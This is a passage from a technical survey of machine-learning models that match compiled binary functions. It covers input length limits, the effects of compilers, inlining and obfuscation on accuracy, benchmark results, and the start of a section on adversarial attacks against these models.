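| The same, without registers and stack slots | 43.8% |

The last step, which only removed information, gave one of the larger gains. Register names mostly reflect the compiler's choices, so a model does better without them. This doesn't apply to constants, which usually come from the source code. The choice of representation matters much less in an easy test. When only the processor changed and the pool size was 100, block statistics reached 92.8% and the full method 95.5%.

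### Input limits

A graph can grow with the function, but most models that read sequences have a maximum length. Published limits differ even for the same model. Massarelli and colleagues cut each function to 150 instructions for SAFE to balance accuracy against training time, and more than 90% of their functions were shorter than that. Uhm and colleagues give SAFE's limit as 512 instructions, and list 500 instructions from random walks for Asm2Vec, 256 tokens for BinShot and 250 for Trex. The original Trex paper gives a limit of 512, and Trex splits longer functions into pieces and averages their embeddings. For jTrans, the 512 possible jump positions imply a limit of about 512 tokens.

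Limits in tokens and limits in instructions are not comparable. The instruction `mov eax, [ebp+8]` is one token in BinShot but eight in Trex, which counts the comma, the brackets and the plus sign separately. If every instruction were like this, Trex's 512 tokens would hold only 64 instructions, while BinShot's 256 tokens would hold 256.

Gu and colleagues found that 256 tokens, one per instruction, were enough for good accuracy with UniASM. That accuracy is an average, so it shows little about how well the model handles long functions that differ only near the end. If two functions share their first 150 instructions, SAFE with its original limit gives them the same embedding, even if the rest differs. Trex avoids this problem by averaging the pieces of a function, but a short distinctive passage then has less weight in a longer function.

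### What language-model methods add

Recent methods keep more of the original text and use models trained on source code or ordinary language. In *CLAP*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match machine code with written explanations. They compiled Ubuntu packages and had GPT-3.5 explain the source code of each function, leaving out details such as variable names that do not survive compilation. They then trained a smaller language model to write similar explanations, which brought the total to 195 million pairs of code and text.

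CLAP has one network for the code and another for the text. Training shows it a function and a large batch of explanations, only one of which is right, and computes

penalty = −log(e^(a·t) / Σ e^(a·tⱼ))

where a is the embedding of the code, t is the embedding of the right explanation and the sum runs over every explanation tⱼ in the batch. The dot product a·t is large when the two embeddings point the same way. With three explanations and products of 2 (for the right one), 0 and 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and the penalty is 0.24. The real batches had 65,536 explanations, which forces the model to make fine distinctions.

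CLAP splits rare words and numbers into smaller pieces instead of replacing them, so it can keep constants, strings and the names of external functions with a limited vocabulary. Its inputs for `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` therefore differ in both the number and the text. CLAP can also compare a function with a written description, which lets an analyst sort functions without labelled examples, for instance by the type of encryption they perform.

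In searches among 10,000 functions compiled at different optimisation levels, CLAP had an average Recall@1 of 83.6% without any training on matching pairs. The fully trained jTrans averaged 53.9%. (Both papers print 57.1% for jTrans, but that is not the average of the six results they report.)

This gain may not be due to the explanations, because CLAP also differs from jTrans in its training data and in keeping constants and strings. *CEBin* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a model from much the same team, reached 84.5% on the same collection of programs without written explanations. It started from the jTrans design, kept numbers and strings, and trained on many more unrelated functions at a time. CEBin first uses embeddings to pick a short list of candidates, then runs a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together. Explanations are therefore not necessary for accuracy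 at this level, although CEBin's second stage gives it an advantage that CLAP lacks.

Explanations could even hurt a search for homologous functions, because they group functions with related purposes, such as two encryption routines that share no code. This grouping is useful for sorting functions by purpose, but the search has to keep such routines apart.

BDLF-Qwen3, a 2026 model that shares one author with CLAP and CEBin, reads both a function's instructions and the C-like code that a decompiler recovers from them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general language model that produces embeddings. They added layers that mix the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that depend on the function, on the reasoning that early layers capture the form of the code and later ones more of its meaning. They trained the model on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, which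 have to hold both the instructions and the decompiled code.

When matching x86 functions to ARM functions in a pool of 10,000, BDLF-Qwen3 placed the true match in the top ten in 38.3% of searches, compared with 28.4% for the best of six other models. The decompilation step replaces raw addresses with function names where it can, so accuracy may be lower when a binary has few names left.

Other methods use a language model only at the end. Fan and colleagues describe Co²FuLL, in which a conventional similarity method proposes candidates and a large language model checks and explains them. They did not test any method of this type, and they warn that results may depend on the model version and the wording of the prompt. A language model may also have seen the test programs during training, which is a serious concern because most tests use well-known open-source software.

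### What each model keeps and drops

The table leaves out length limits. The entry on numbers for Asm2Vec follows the description by Pei and colleagues.

| Model | Representation | Information kept | Information dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteria | Syntax tree | Tree shape, node types, number of callees | Values of constants and strings, callee names, identity of variables |
| Genius, Gemini | CFG with block statistics | Jumps between blocks, counts of calls and instruction types | Instruction order within blocks, registers, exact operations |
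| SAFE | Instruction sequence | Operations, registers, numbers up to 5,000 | Larger numbers, addresses, strings, jump destinations |
| BinShot | Instruction sequence | Instructions in file order | CFG |
| jTrans | Instruction sequence with linked jumps | Operations, registers, direct jumps, names of external callees | Values of constants and strings, names of internal callees |
| Asm2Vec | Random walks over the CFG | Instructions along possible paths, names of library callees | Numbers, any path the walks miss |
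| Trex | Instruction sequence, with execution traces in training | Operations, registers, learned effects of instructions | Probably the values of constants |
| HermesSim | Graph of data, control and effect edges | Flow of values, branches, necessary order, constants | Registers, stack slots, instruction positions |
| CLAP, CEBin | Instruction sequence with little normalisation | Operations, registers, constants, strings | Little |
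| BDLF-Qwen3 | Instructions and decompiled code | Both versions of the function, recovered names | Raw addresses that the decompiler can replace with names |

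## How compilers and processor types change a function

Two builds of the same source function can differ in optimisation level, compiler, compiler version and processor type. Researchers have paid most attention to processor type, the only one that varied in Asteria's training data, but the optimisation level and compiler often change a function more.

### What each setting changes

GCC and Clang, two of the most widely used C compilers, have optimisation levels from O0 (almost none) to O3 (the most), and a level called Os that aims for small files. The build of `clamp_length` in the previous section was an optimised one. A simplified x64 build at O0 looks more like this:

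```
      push  rbp
      mov   rbp, rsp
      sub   rsp, 16
      mov   [rbp-4], edi     ; store n in memory
      cmp   [rbp-4], 512     ; compare n with 512
      jle   L2
      lea   rdi, [message]
      call  log_error
      mov   eax, 512
      jmp   L3               ; go to the shared exit
L2:   mov   eax, [rbp-4]     ; read n back from memory
L3:   leave
      ret
```

The function now has 13 instructions instead of eight. Both paths end at a shared exit, so the CFG has four blocks instead of three. The AST should change less, because a decompiler usually removes the detour through memory, but the AST may still show the shared exit as an extra assignment followed by a single `return`. Higher optimization levels can also unroll loops, which repeats the loop's body in the instructions and often in the AST.

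GCC and Clang use the same names for their optimization levels but apply different techniques at each. Kim and colleagues found that Clang at O0 adds dummy blocks to ARM and MIPS code that only jump to the next block. Above O0 on ARM, GCC uses instructions that take effect only if a condition holds, while Clang uses ordinary instructions and jumps. In the Asteria paper's example, GCC compiled `histsizesetfn` to a single block on ARM. Clang would probably have produced several blocks for the same processor, so the single block probably results from the choice of compiler as well as the processor.

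GCC also makes altered copies of some functions. At O3 it produced three copies of `get_data`, a function in the file-inspection tool `readelf`, while Clang produced none.

Compiling a function for a different processor changes its instructions and registers but often preserves its structure. Some differences begin in the source code. OpenSSL, for example, contains assembly code for particular processors, so the "same" function can come from different source lines. Other differences come from the analysis tools, so some of the measured effect of changing processors is due to the tool. Kim and colleagues found that IDA Pro failed to follow some indirect jumps in MIPS code from Clang. It also got the size of some `switch` tables wrong, especially on ARM, which left parts of the CFG missing.

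### How much each setting matters

Kim and colleagues measured these effects on BinKit, the collection of binaries described in the first section. It covers eight processor types, five optimisation levels and nine compiler versions (five of GCC and four of Clang). Their model, TikNib, is deliberately simple. It has 47 hand-made features to choose from, such as the numbers of blocks, loops, callers and arithmetic instructions. For each feature, it computes the relative difference between the two functions' values, A and B:

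δ = |A − B| / max(A, B)

The similarity is 1 minus the average of these differences. Suppose the only features are the numbers of blocks, instructions and callees. The two x64 builds of `clamp_length` have 3 and 4 blocks (δ = 0.25), 8 and 13 instructions (δ = 0.38) and one callee each (δ = 0). The average is 0.21, so the similarity is 0.79.

The researchers paired each function with one homologous function and one unrelated function, both built with the same settings. Most tests changed only one setting. The last column below applies the formula from the first section to a pool of 10,000 unrelated functions.

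| Difference between the two builds | AUC | Average number of wrong functions above the true match |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new version of one compiler | 1.00 | Up to about 50 |
| x86 and ARM | 1.00 | Up to about 50 |
| Any two processor types | 0.98 | About 200 |
| GCC and Clang | 0.97 | About 300 |
| Any two optimisation levels | 0.96 | About 400 |
| GCC 4 at O0 for 32-bit ARM, and Clang 7 at O3 for 64-bit MIPS | 0.93 | About 700 |

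Changing the optimisation level puts about twice as many wrong functions above the true match as changing the processor, even though the AUCs look close. These figures are favourable because TikNib selected its features separately for each test, whereas an analyst who does not know how a binary was built would need to use the same features for every case.

TikNib nevertheless compared well with VulSeeker, a neural model that combines control flow with data flow. On the smaller of two datasets from the VulSeeker study, TikNib's AUC was 0.972 and VulSeeker's published figure was 0.99. On the larger one, which had more processor types and compiler versions, TikNib reached 0.978 and VulSeeker 0.885. Simple counts so seem enough to score well on random pairs.

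Kim and colleagues also searched OpenSSL, which has about 5,000 functions, for the one with the Heartbleed bug. They used three 64-bit processor types, four compiler versions, and optimization levels O2 and O3. TikNib ranked the vulnerable function first in 89% of 552 searches, but in only 66% of those that started from an ARM build and looked for a MIPS one. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one function and left out O0 and O1.

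Another experiment added the number and types of each function's arguments and its return type, taken from the source code. The AUC reached at least 0.99 in every test, even for the worst combination in the table. Types are very useful for matching because they stay the same unless the source changes. But stripped binaries don't contain them, so an analyst would have to infer them with a tool that makes some errors.

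Learned models also have trouble when several settings change at once. They had low ranking scores in the hardest test by Marcelli and colleagues.

### Inlining

Inlining a callee removes the overhead of the call and lets the compiler optimise the caller and callee together. The binary function given to a similarity model then contains code from two or more source functions.

*1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of `scm_send`, a vulnerable function in Linux. The compiler copied `scm_send` and another function it calls into its caller, `netlink_sendmsg`, leaving no separate `scm_send` in the binary. A search for `scm_send` can at best find `netlink_sendmsg`, which also contains a lot of other code. The two are not homologous by the definition used here, although an analyst would certainly want to find the match.

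Programmers can force or forbid inlining, but otherwise the compiler decides. GCC ranks the calls it could inline by expected benefit, then inlines them in that order until the added code reaches a limit. Clang weighs the benefits and drawbacks of inlining each call. From O1, GCC also inlines functions that are private to one source file and called from only one place. Clang does very little inlining until O2, so the two compilers can produce quite different sets of functions at O1.

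Jia and colleagues compiled 88 projects with debugging information, which links each instruction to a source line. If a binary function had instructions from more than one source function, they counted it as containing inlined code. In the 51 packages that BinKit also uses, the share of such functions was 2.7% at O0, 18.4% at O1, 26.4% at O2 and 39.3% at O3. In a release build of the Chromium browser, it was 57.9%. Link-time optimisation, which allows inlining between source files, raised the share above 70% for one set of programs at O3. The study did not count inlined library functions, so the true shares may be higher.

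The researchers then tested several existing tools:

- CodeCMR matches binary functions to source functions. Between O0 and O3, its Recall@1 fell by about 30% for functions with inlined code and only slightly for the rest. It was nearly 80% when the inlined code was shorter than the original function, but dropped to zero once the inlined code was longer.
- SAFE's similarity scores for homologous functions fell by about 20% between optimisation levels without inlining and by more than 40% with it.
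- VulSeeker gave an average similarity of 94% at O3 to vulnerable functions with no inlined code. The average was 81% if the vulnerable function had absorbed others, and 56% if another function had absorbed it. About 30% of the vulnerable functions were in the last group.

The CodeCMR result is the strongest of these because it measures ranking. A lower similarity score does less harm if the scores of unrelated functions also fall, and the SAFE and VulSeeker results don't show whether this happened. Functions with inlined code may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as length, so the drop from O0 to O3 within each group is better evidence than the gap between the groups.

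Kim and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they compared normal builds with builds that had inlining switched off, TikNib's AUC was 0.995 at O1, 0.981 at O2 and 0.967 at O3. The two studies are compatible because most functions in these packages contain no inlined code even at O3, so an average over all functions hides large losses on the others. The BinKit test also can't include functions that exist only inside their callers, because they have no binary version of their own.

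### Built-in instructions and added calls

A call can also disappear because the compiler has its own version of a library function. Many programs call `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory. Yang and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that GCC may replace this call on x86 with a few instructions that copy the data directly. A build for another processor may keep the call.

The x86 build then has one fewer callee, and its AST has assignments where the other build's AST has a call. The x86 build also loses the name `memcpy`. This affects jTrans, which reads the names of external callees, and Asteria-Pro, which uses them to filter and re-rank candidates. Yang and colleagues list these replacements as one of two main causes of Asteria-Pro's false positives.

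Compilers also add calls. A 32-bit processor usually has no single instruction for dividing 64-bit numbers, so GCC inserts a call to a helper function, `__udivdi3`. Most 64-bit processors can do the division in one instruction. A function that divides two such numbers and has no calls in its source code can therefore have a callee on one processor and none on another.

The compiler can cause the same difference on a single processor. Some 32-bit x86 code has to find its own address in memory. GCC generates a tiny function for this and calls it, while Clang puts the step directly into the code. Kim and colleagues removed compiler-generated functions, about 4% of the total, from their test, but the calls to them can still change the call counts of ordinary functions.

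### What one missing callee does to Asteria's score

Suppose a function called `handle_request` calls `parse_header`, `check_length` and `send_reply`, and all three are long enough for Asteria to count. One compiler keeps the three calls. Another inlines `parse_header`, which calls nothing itself, and leaves two. The callee term is then

e^(−|3 − 2|) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

With an AST similarity of 0.95, the final score is 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.35, far below the 0.84 threshold in Asteria's firmware search. The AST similarity would probably also be below 0.95, since one tree now includes the body of `parse_header`.

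Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the true match would still rank below any unrelated function that has the same number of callees as the query and an AST similarity above 0.37.

The result also depends on how many other functions `parse_header` calls, because those calls move into `handle_request`. If `parse_header` calls one other function, both builds of `handle_request` have three callees and the term stays at 1, even though the trees differ. If it calls three, the callee counts are 3 and 5, and the term falls to 0.14.

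Yang and colleagues set a minimum callee length in Asteria to prevent this. If `parse_header` were shorter than the minimum, Asteria would count two callees in both builds and the term would be 1. The safeguard works as long as compilers inline only small functions.

Compilers often inline long functions, copying their code into the functions that call them. Jia and colleagues found tens of thousands of inlined functions with more than 100 lines of source code, and thousands with more than 1,000. The longest had 19,083 lines, and GCC inlined it at O1 into a function of fewer than ten lines because nothing else called it. Half of all the inlined functions were longer than the function they were copied into.

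A higher limit would cover more of these cases, but it would also discard callees that help tell functions apart. The 2021 paper does not give Asteria's limit. Any fixed limit can also create mismatches. If the limit is 20 instructions, a callee with 18 on x86 and 22 on ARM counts only in the ARM build.

Jia and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often this matters. They compared homologous functions across all the processors, compilers and optimisation levels in the BinKit packages. In about 30% of pairs, the two builds contained code from different sets of source functions, nearly always because one build had inlined functions that the other had not. Asteria would not fail on all of these pairs, since some of the inlined functions would be below its limit. The share would also be smaller if both builds used the same optimisation level.

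### Asteria's results across compilers

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran search tests on x86 code compiled with GCC, Clang and Intel's icc. The table gives the MRR for each pair of compilers.

| Model | GCC and Clang | GCC and icc | Clang and icc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteria | 0.624 | 0.319 | 0.328 |
| Diaphora | 0.727 | 0.370 | 0.384 |
| Gemini | 0.234 | 0.121 | 0.080 |
| Trex | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
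| SAFE | 0.058 | 0.187 | 0.076 |

Asteria's MRR is 0.734 across processors. It falls somewhat between GCC and Clang, and by more than half when one of the compilers is icc. Between GCC and icc, Asteria ranked the true match first in 24.4% of searches and in the top ten in 46.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to icc's more aggressive optimisation, which affected every model except SAFE.

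Diaphora beat Asteria on all three pairs, although it involves no learning. It assigns a prime number to each type of AST node, multiplies the primes together and compares the products. Yang and colleagues suggest that GCC and Clang produce similar trees because they optimise code in similar ways. They also suggest that Asteria did worse because its training data did not include different compilers.

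This explanation is plausible, but the callee term could also cause part of the gap, and the test does not separate the two causes. The callee term lowers Asteria's similarity score whenever two compilers inline different functions, while Diaphora's tree comparison has no such penalty.

Diaphora's MRR across processors was only 0.020, yet a simple count of AST nodes by type, which uses much the same information, worked well on random pairs. Diaphora's poor result may be due more to how it turns products into scores than to the trees, so it is weak evidence that ASTs change more between processors than between compilers.

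By 2025, newer models such as HermesSim scored higher than earlier ones at matching functions compiled for different processors. But when the compiler and optimisation level could vary too, even HermesSim ranked a wrong function first in more than half of searches.

Tests labelled "across processors" also vary widely in difficulty. BDLF-Qwen3's low score between x86 and ARM in 2026 was still the best in its comparison, so it probably reflects harder functions rather than a weaker model. The 2023 results remain the direct evidence of how a change of compiler affects Asteria.

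## How obfuscation changes what the models see

An obfuscator can change a function in some of the same ways as a compiler, such as adding instructions or splitting blocks, but it does so on purpose and can go much further. How much accuracy a model loses depends largely on whether the obfuscator changes the part of the function that the model takes as input.

Most of the recent evidence comes from two 2026 studies, neither of which tested Asteria. Their results seem to conflict. Uhm and colleagues found that standard transformations can make a model miss most homologous pairs, while Fan and colleagues measured much smaller losses.

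### Four common transformations

Instruction substitution replaces an arithmetic or logical operation with a longer sequence that gives the same result. It changes the instruction sequence and the number of instructions in a block, but not the CFG.

Bogus control flow adds blocks that never run. They sit behind conditions that always have the same result, but that is hard for an analysis tool to detect. These blocks add nodes and edges to the CFG and make the instruction sequence longer.

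Control-flow flattening puts a function's blocks side by side and adds a central `switch` that picks the next one to run. In `clamp_length`, the `switch` would come between the first block and the other two. Flattening disturbs the CFG most, because the edges no longer show which block originally led to which.

Block reordering moves blocks to different places in the file and adjusts the jumps so that the code still runs in the original order. This changes the instruction sequence but leaves the CFG essentially the same.

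Obfuscator-LLVM, a tool built on the same compiler framework as Clang, applies substitution, bogus control flow and flattening during compilation. Security researchers developed block reordering separately, to vary a program's layout in memory and make it harder for an attacker to reuse pieces of the program's code.

### Which changes hurt which models

Uhm and colleagues compiled 12 software packages into 620 binaries and applied eight transformations to produce 9,565 variants. The packages include the web server nginx, the remote-access program PuTTY and a collection of benchmark programs. All the binaries are x64 code compiled with Clang at optimization levels O0 to O3. The functions in a homologous pair differed only in the transformation, so ordinary compilation can't explain the losses. The researchers chose changes for their effect on a particular model only in a separate experiment.

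The table shows the recall of three of their six models on code from Obfuscator-LLVM.

| Model | No obfuscation | Substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.589 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| Gemini | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.577 | 0.294 | 0.183 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.675 | 0.595 | 0.393 |

Substitution made almost no difference to these models. Genius and Gemini count arithmetic instructions without distinguishing between operations. Many functions also contain little arithmetic. `clamp_length` has none, so substitution would probably leave it unchanged.

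Flattening damaged the two graph models far more. Gemini builds its embedding by passing information between neighbouring blocks, and after flattening most blocks have the same neighbour, the central `switch`. The statistics of each original block may survive, but the graph contains little information about how the blocks relate. With all three transformations applied together, Gemini's recall fell by 0.722, and the model missed more than four fifths of the homologous pairs.

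Asm2Vec also uses the CFG, since its random walks follow the edges. It lost less, probably because it learns from the instructions along each walk rather than from the shape of the graph. But with all three transformations combined, it lost 0.395, more than the sum of the three separate losses (0.312). Tests of single transformations can therefore understate the effect of a combination.

BinShot, which reads instructions in file order and ignores the CFG, withstood Obfuscator-LLVM much better than the graph models. The ranking reversed when Uhm and colleagues reordered the blocks. The next table gives recall before and after block reordering, and before and after small "in-place" changes, which swap registers, replace instructions with equivalent ones or reorder instructions without moving whole blocks.

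| Model | Block reordering | In-place changes |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.952 → 0.907 | 0.943 → 0.564 |
| Gemini | 0.905 → 0.857 | 0.886 → 0.554 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.698 → 0.687 | 0.819 → 0.733 |
| SAFE | 0.762 → 0.695 | 0.782 → 0.509 |
| Trex | 0.897 → 0.861 | 0.905 → 0.831 |
| BinShot | 0.972 → 0.036 | 0.953 → 0.271 |

Block reordering preserves everything that Genius and Gemini use, and their scores fell little. It is close to the worst case for BinShot, which cannot detect that a moved block still runs at the same point. SAFE also processes instructions in file order, but its score fell by only 0.067. Uhm and colleagues attribute this to its attention step, which adds up weighted instructions and so makes their order less important.

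One explanation given for Trex's resistance to obfuscation is that it learned from micro-traces. Another likely reason is that Trex averages its token embeddings, which should make it less sensitive to the order of blocks.

BinShot's success on flattened code is harder to explain, since flattening also changes the instruction sequence. One possibility is that the compiler leaves most of the original blocks in roughly their original order in the file, with new code between them. The tests also used different versions of Clang (9 for reordering and 19 for Obfuscator-LLVM), although BinShot's high recall before reordering suggests that the version was not the problem.

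The in-place results don't fit the pattern well either. Gemini doesn't use registers or the order of instructions within a block, so most of these changes should not affect it, yet its recall fell by 0.332. Replacing instructions with equivalent ones could change its counts of each instruction category, but substitution by Obfuscator-LLVM had almost no effect. Uhm and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also acknowledge that the in-place method has not been formally verified, so they can't guarantee that every variant behaves exactly like the original. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than those for flattening.

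Two other transformations add instructions at the start of a function. In one, the added instructions run but cancel each other out. Recall dropped sharply for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot and moderately for Trex. It hardly changed for Genius and Gemini, because only the first block was different. The average addition was about 7 to 25 instructions, which is a lot for a short function.

In the other case, the program jumps over the added instructions, so they never run. This time Asm2Vec lost least, probably because its walks follow possible paths and skip the unreachable code. Genius and Gemini lost more than before, because the jump creates a new block.

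No single way of representing a function performed best across these tests. Asm2Vec had fairly small losses in most of them, but it started with the lowest or nearly the lowest recall. All the transformations are mild by commercial standards. Uhm and colleagues left out encrypted and compressed code, as well as commercial protection tools such as Themida and VMProtect.

### The EXHIB benchmark

Fan and colleagues used 125 libraries for EXHIB's obfuscation dataset, in which only the obfuscation varies. They applied Obfuscator-LLVM and Tigress, a tool that transforms source code, and added existing binaries made with Hikari, an unmaintained obfuscator. The dataset has 139,045 functions, 29,250 of them for testing. Like most benchmarks, it excludes functions with fewer than five basic blocks.

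The firmware dataset contains code from three hardware vendors' development kits, compiled with 15 versions of an ARM compiler at six optimisation levels. For independently written code, Fan and colleagues collected C programs from 16 programming contests. They treated two programs as a match if they solved the same problem and as unrelated otherwise.

The study tested nine models, including four not yet described in this report. Two of these, FCatalog and FunctionSimSearch, compute hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when the input changes slightly. FCatalog hashes a function's raw bytes, while FunctionSimSearch also uses its control-flow graph. Zeek combines data-flow analysis with a neural network. The fourth is a graph model from the SAFE team that learns an embedding for each block's instructions.

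The table gives the AUC on each dataset. In the standard and firmware columns, only the optimisation level varies.

| Model | Standard | Obfuscated | Firmware | Independently written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SAFE team's graph model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
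| SAFE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Zeek | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Trex | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Fan and colleagues summarise the losses as about 5–10% on obfuscated code, 10–20% on firmware and 20–30% on independently written code. Compared with the standard column above, the average AUC is lower by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.16 respectively. The size of the loss depends on which standard test is used for comparison. In another, where the processor, compiler and optimisation level could all vary, the average AUC was 0.83, the same as on obfuscated code, and five of the nine models scored higher on obfuscated code. On average, obfuscation in EXHIB is about as hard as a broad mixture of ordinary compiler changes.

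The models' results vary widely around the average. On obfuscated code, HermesSim's AUC and the share of searches in which it ranked the true match first both rounded to 1.00. Obfuscation adds to the flow of values recorded in HermesSim's graph, but the original calculations must remain in some form for the program to work.

Independently written programs have no such common core. The matching pair that HermesSim scored lowest was two solutions to a simple problem about whether a train stops at a given station. One program loops to move the train along the line one station at a time, while the other just compares the station numbers. They give the same answers through entirely different calculations, so a graph of those calculations is little help in matching them.

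SAFE had the highest AUC on these programs (0.86), followed by Gemini and Trex. Fan and colleagues attribute Trex's result to its micro-traces, which they think capture behaviour shared by different programs. But Trex doesn't run functions when it compares them, and SAFE and Gemini scored slightly higher without using traces. Every model had low search accuracy, and the best Recall@1 was 0.34, for Trex.

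EXHIB also includes a malware dataset, on which most models did well. With different compilers, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. However, Fan and colleagues compiled the samples themselves from public source code, without the obfuscation that malware authors often add, so the results don't show that the models can handle malware as analysts usually find it.

### Why the losses differ so much

Gemini missed over 80% of homologous pairs in one study and had an AUC of 0.84 in the other. Part of the difference could come from the measures, since recall depends on a threshold and AUC does not. Suppose two homologous pairs score 0.95 and 0.90 before obfuscation and 0.75 and 0.70 afterwards, while every unrelated pair stays below 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, recall falls from 1 to 0, but the AUC remains 1 because both homologous pairs still score higher than every unrelated pair. An analyst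 could restore the recall by lowering the threshold.

Gemini's problem in the test by Uhm and colleagues appears to be more serious than that, because its precision also fell, from 0.865 to 0.508. Its precision and recall imply that, for every 100 homologous pairs in the test, Gemini accepted about 14 unrelated pairs before obfuscation. After obfuscation, it accepted about 18 unrelated pairs and 18 of the 100 homologous pairs. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, Gemini was doing no better than guessing at that threshold.

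EXHIB's search results also look worse than its AUCs. Between the test where all the ordinary compiler settings could vary and the test on obfuscated code, Gemini's AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, but its Recall@1 fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Trex had a lower AUC than Gemini on obfuscated code (0.75) but twice its Recall@1 (0.32). The candidates came from different datasets, so the drop in Gemini's Recall@1 is only a rough measure of the effect of obfuscation, but "a moderate loss" still describes the pair test better than the search test.

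Training is probably a larger part of the explanation. Fan and colleagues trained the models on obfuscated functions from other projects before testing them, except for Trex, which they used without retraining. A model can learn from such examples that a central `switch` or an extra branch doesn't indicate a different function. Uhm and colleagues don't state whether their models were trained on obfuscated code or which threshold each used.

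The pattern in EXHIB fits this explanation. Five of the models are neural networks that learn from labelled pairs: Gemini, SAFE, Zeek, HermesSim and the SAFE team's graph model. Their AUCs changed by between −0.07 and +0.04 relative to the test across optimisation levels. The AUCs of the other four fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Of these, FCatalog involves no learning, Asm2Vec doesn't use labelled pairs, and Trex wasn't trained on this dataset. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since the models differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare one model's results with and without obfuscated training data.

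TikNib, Kim and colleagues' model based on simple counts, had an AUC of 0.95 when Obfuscator-LLVM applied all three transformations, again with counts selected for the test. Obfuscation made most of the counts much less informative, but not those that describe calls between functions, because Obfuscator-LLVM only changes code inside a function. The AUC was still 0.91 when the processor, compiler and optimisation level were also very different.

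The choice of obfuscator also affects the scores, though it doesn't explain the gap between the studies. In EXHIB, nearly every model had an AUC of 0.98 or more on code from Tigress. Even FCatalog, which only compares raw bytes, reached 1.00, so the five Tigress transformations in the test probably left much of each function intact. Tigress can also translate a function into instructions for a made-up processor, which would be much harder to match, but the test did not include this. Removing the Tigress code barely changes the AUCs (Gemini's is still 0.84 and SAFE's is 0.93), so these easy cases did not inflate the overall scores by much.

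Within the LLVM-based tools, however, EXHIB mixes mild and severe settings. Its score for Gemini is an average that includes flattening but also substitution, which hardly affected the model in the other study. The recall of 0.183 covers only the most severe combination.

Obfuscation remains a problem despite HermesSim's perfect score. *ORCAS* tested HermesSim on the same three-part combination with 100 unrelated pairs for every homologous one. HermesSim averaged 0.764 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and SAFE averaged 0.053.

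### Asteria under obfuscation

A short literature search found no published test of Asteria or Asteria-Pro on obfuscated binaries, though one may exist. The expectations that follow are therefore inferred from Asteria's design rather than measured.

Flattening would probably do the most harm. Yang and colleagues found ASTs to be stable across processors, but that would not help here, because Obfuscator-LLVM changes the program before the compiler generates processor instructions. The decompiler would treat the flattened structure as part of the program and is unlikely to undo it. The new tree would probably have a loop around a large `switch` in place of the original nested `if` statements and loops. Asteria has separate labels for all of these, and its network combines them on the way up to the root, so the embedding could change a great deal.

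Bogus control flow would add branches to the tree unless the decompiler detected that they never run. The effect should be greatest for small functions. A few extra statements could double the 16-node tree of `histsizesetfn` but would barely change a tree with several hundred nodes.

Substitution might matter more for Asteria than it did for Gemini, because Asteria labels addition, subtraction and other operations differently. A longer replacement sequence would also add nodes, although a decompiler can sometimes simplify such sequences.

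Block reordering should have little effect on Asteria, because a decompiler reconstructs the code's structure from the jumps, not from where the blocks are in the file. Swapping registers should be mostly harmless too, because Asteria gives every variable the same label. If the decompiler handles the modified code correctly, Asteria would probably respond to these changes more like Gemini than like BinShot.

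The callee count could help Asteria match obfuscated functions, because Obfuscator-LLVM leaves calls between functions alone. The count should usually stay the same, which should keep Asteria's callee term at 1. Ordinary inlining can change the count more than Obfuscator-LLVM does.

However, if obfuscation lengthens a short callee past Asteria's minimum length, Asteria counts that callee only in the obfuscated build, which cuts the final score to 37% of what it would otherwise be, even if the trees are still similar. How often this happens would depend on the minimum and on how many short callees a program has.

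Obfuscation would also slow Asteria down, because Asteria has to analyse each binary with IDA Pro first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, IDA Pro took about 15 times as long per binary on obfuscated code as on ordinary code.

Asteria was trained only on ordinary gcc builds with default settings, so it could not learn which changes to a tree come from an obfuscator. Its results on flattened code would therefore probably be closer to the collapse that Uhm and colleagues found for Gemini than to the moderate losses in EXHIB.

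## Tests in which the changes are chosen to mislead the model

The obfuscators in the previous section are not tailored to the model being tested, so the model's accuracy on obfuscated code is an average. The moderate average loss that Fan and colleagues measured could be spread evenly across functions or concentrated in a few that the model misses completely.

Suppose a model matches 95% of the obfuscated versions of some function. An adversary who makes 50 versions at random and checks each one against the model has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that the model misses, assuming the misses are independent. If the adversary releases only a version that the model misses, the 95% average no longer describes how well the model does on released code. The adversary can also do much better than random trial by using the model's scores to see which changes bring it closer to a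 mistake.

### Two aims and several levels of access

In an untargeted attack, the adversary tries to hide a true match, so that a homologous pair gets a low score. In a targeted attack, the adversary tries to create a false match between a function and an unrelated one chosen in advance. In both cases, the changed function must still do what the original did. False matches are harder to create because the embedding has to end up near one particular function, whereas hiding a match only requires moving the embedding far enough from the original in any direction.

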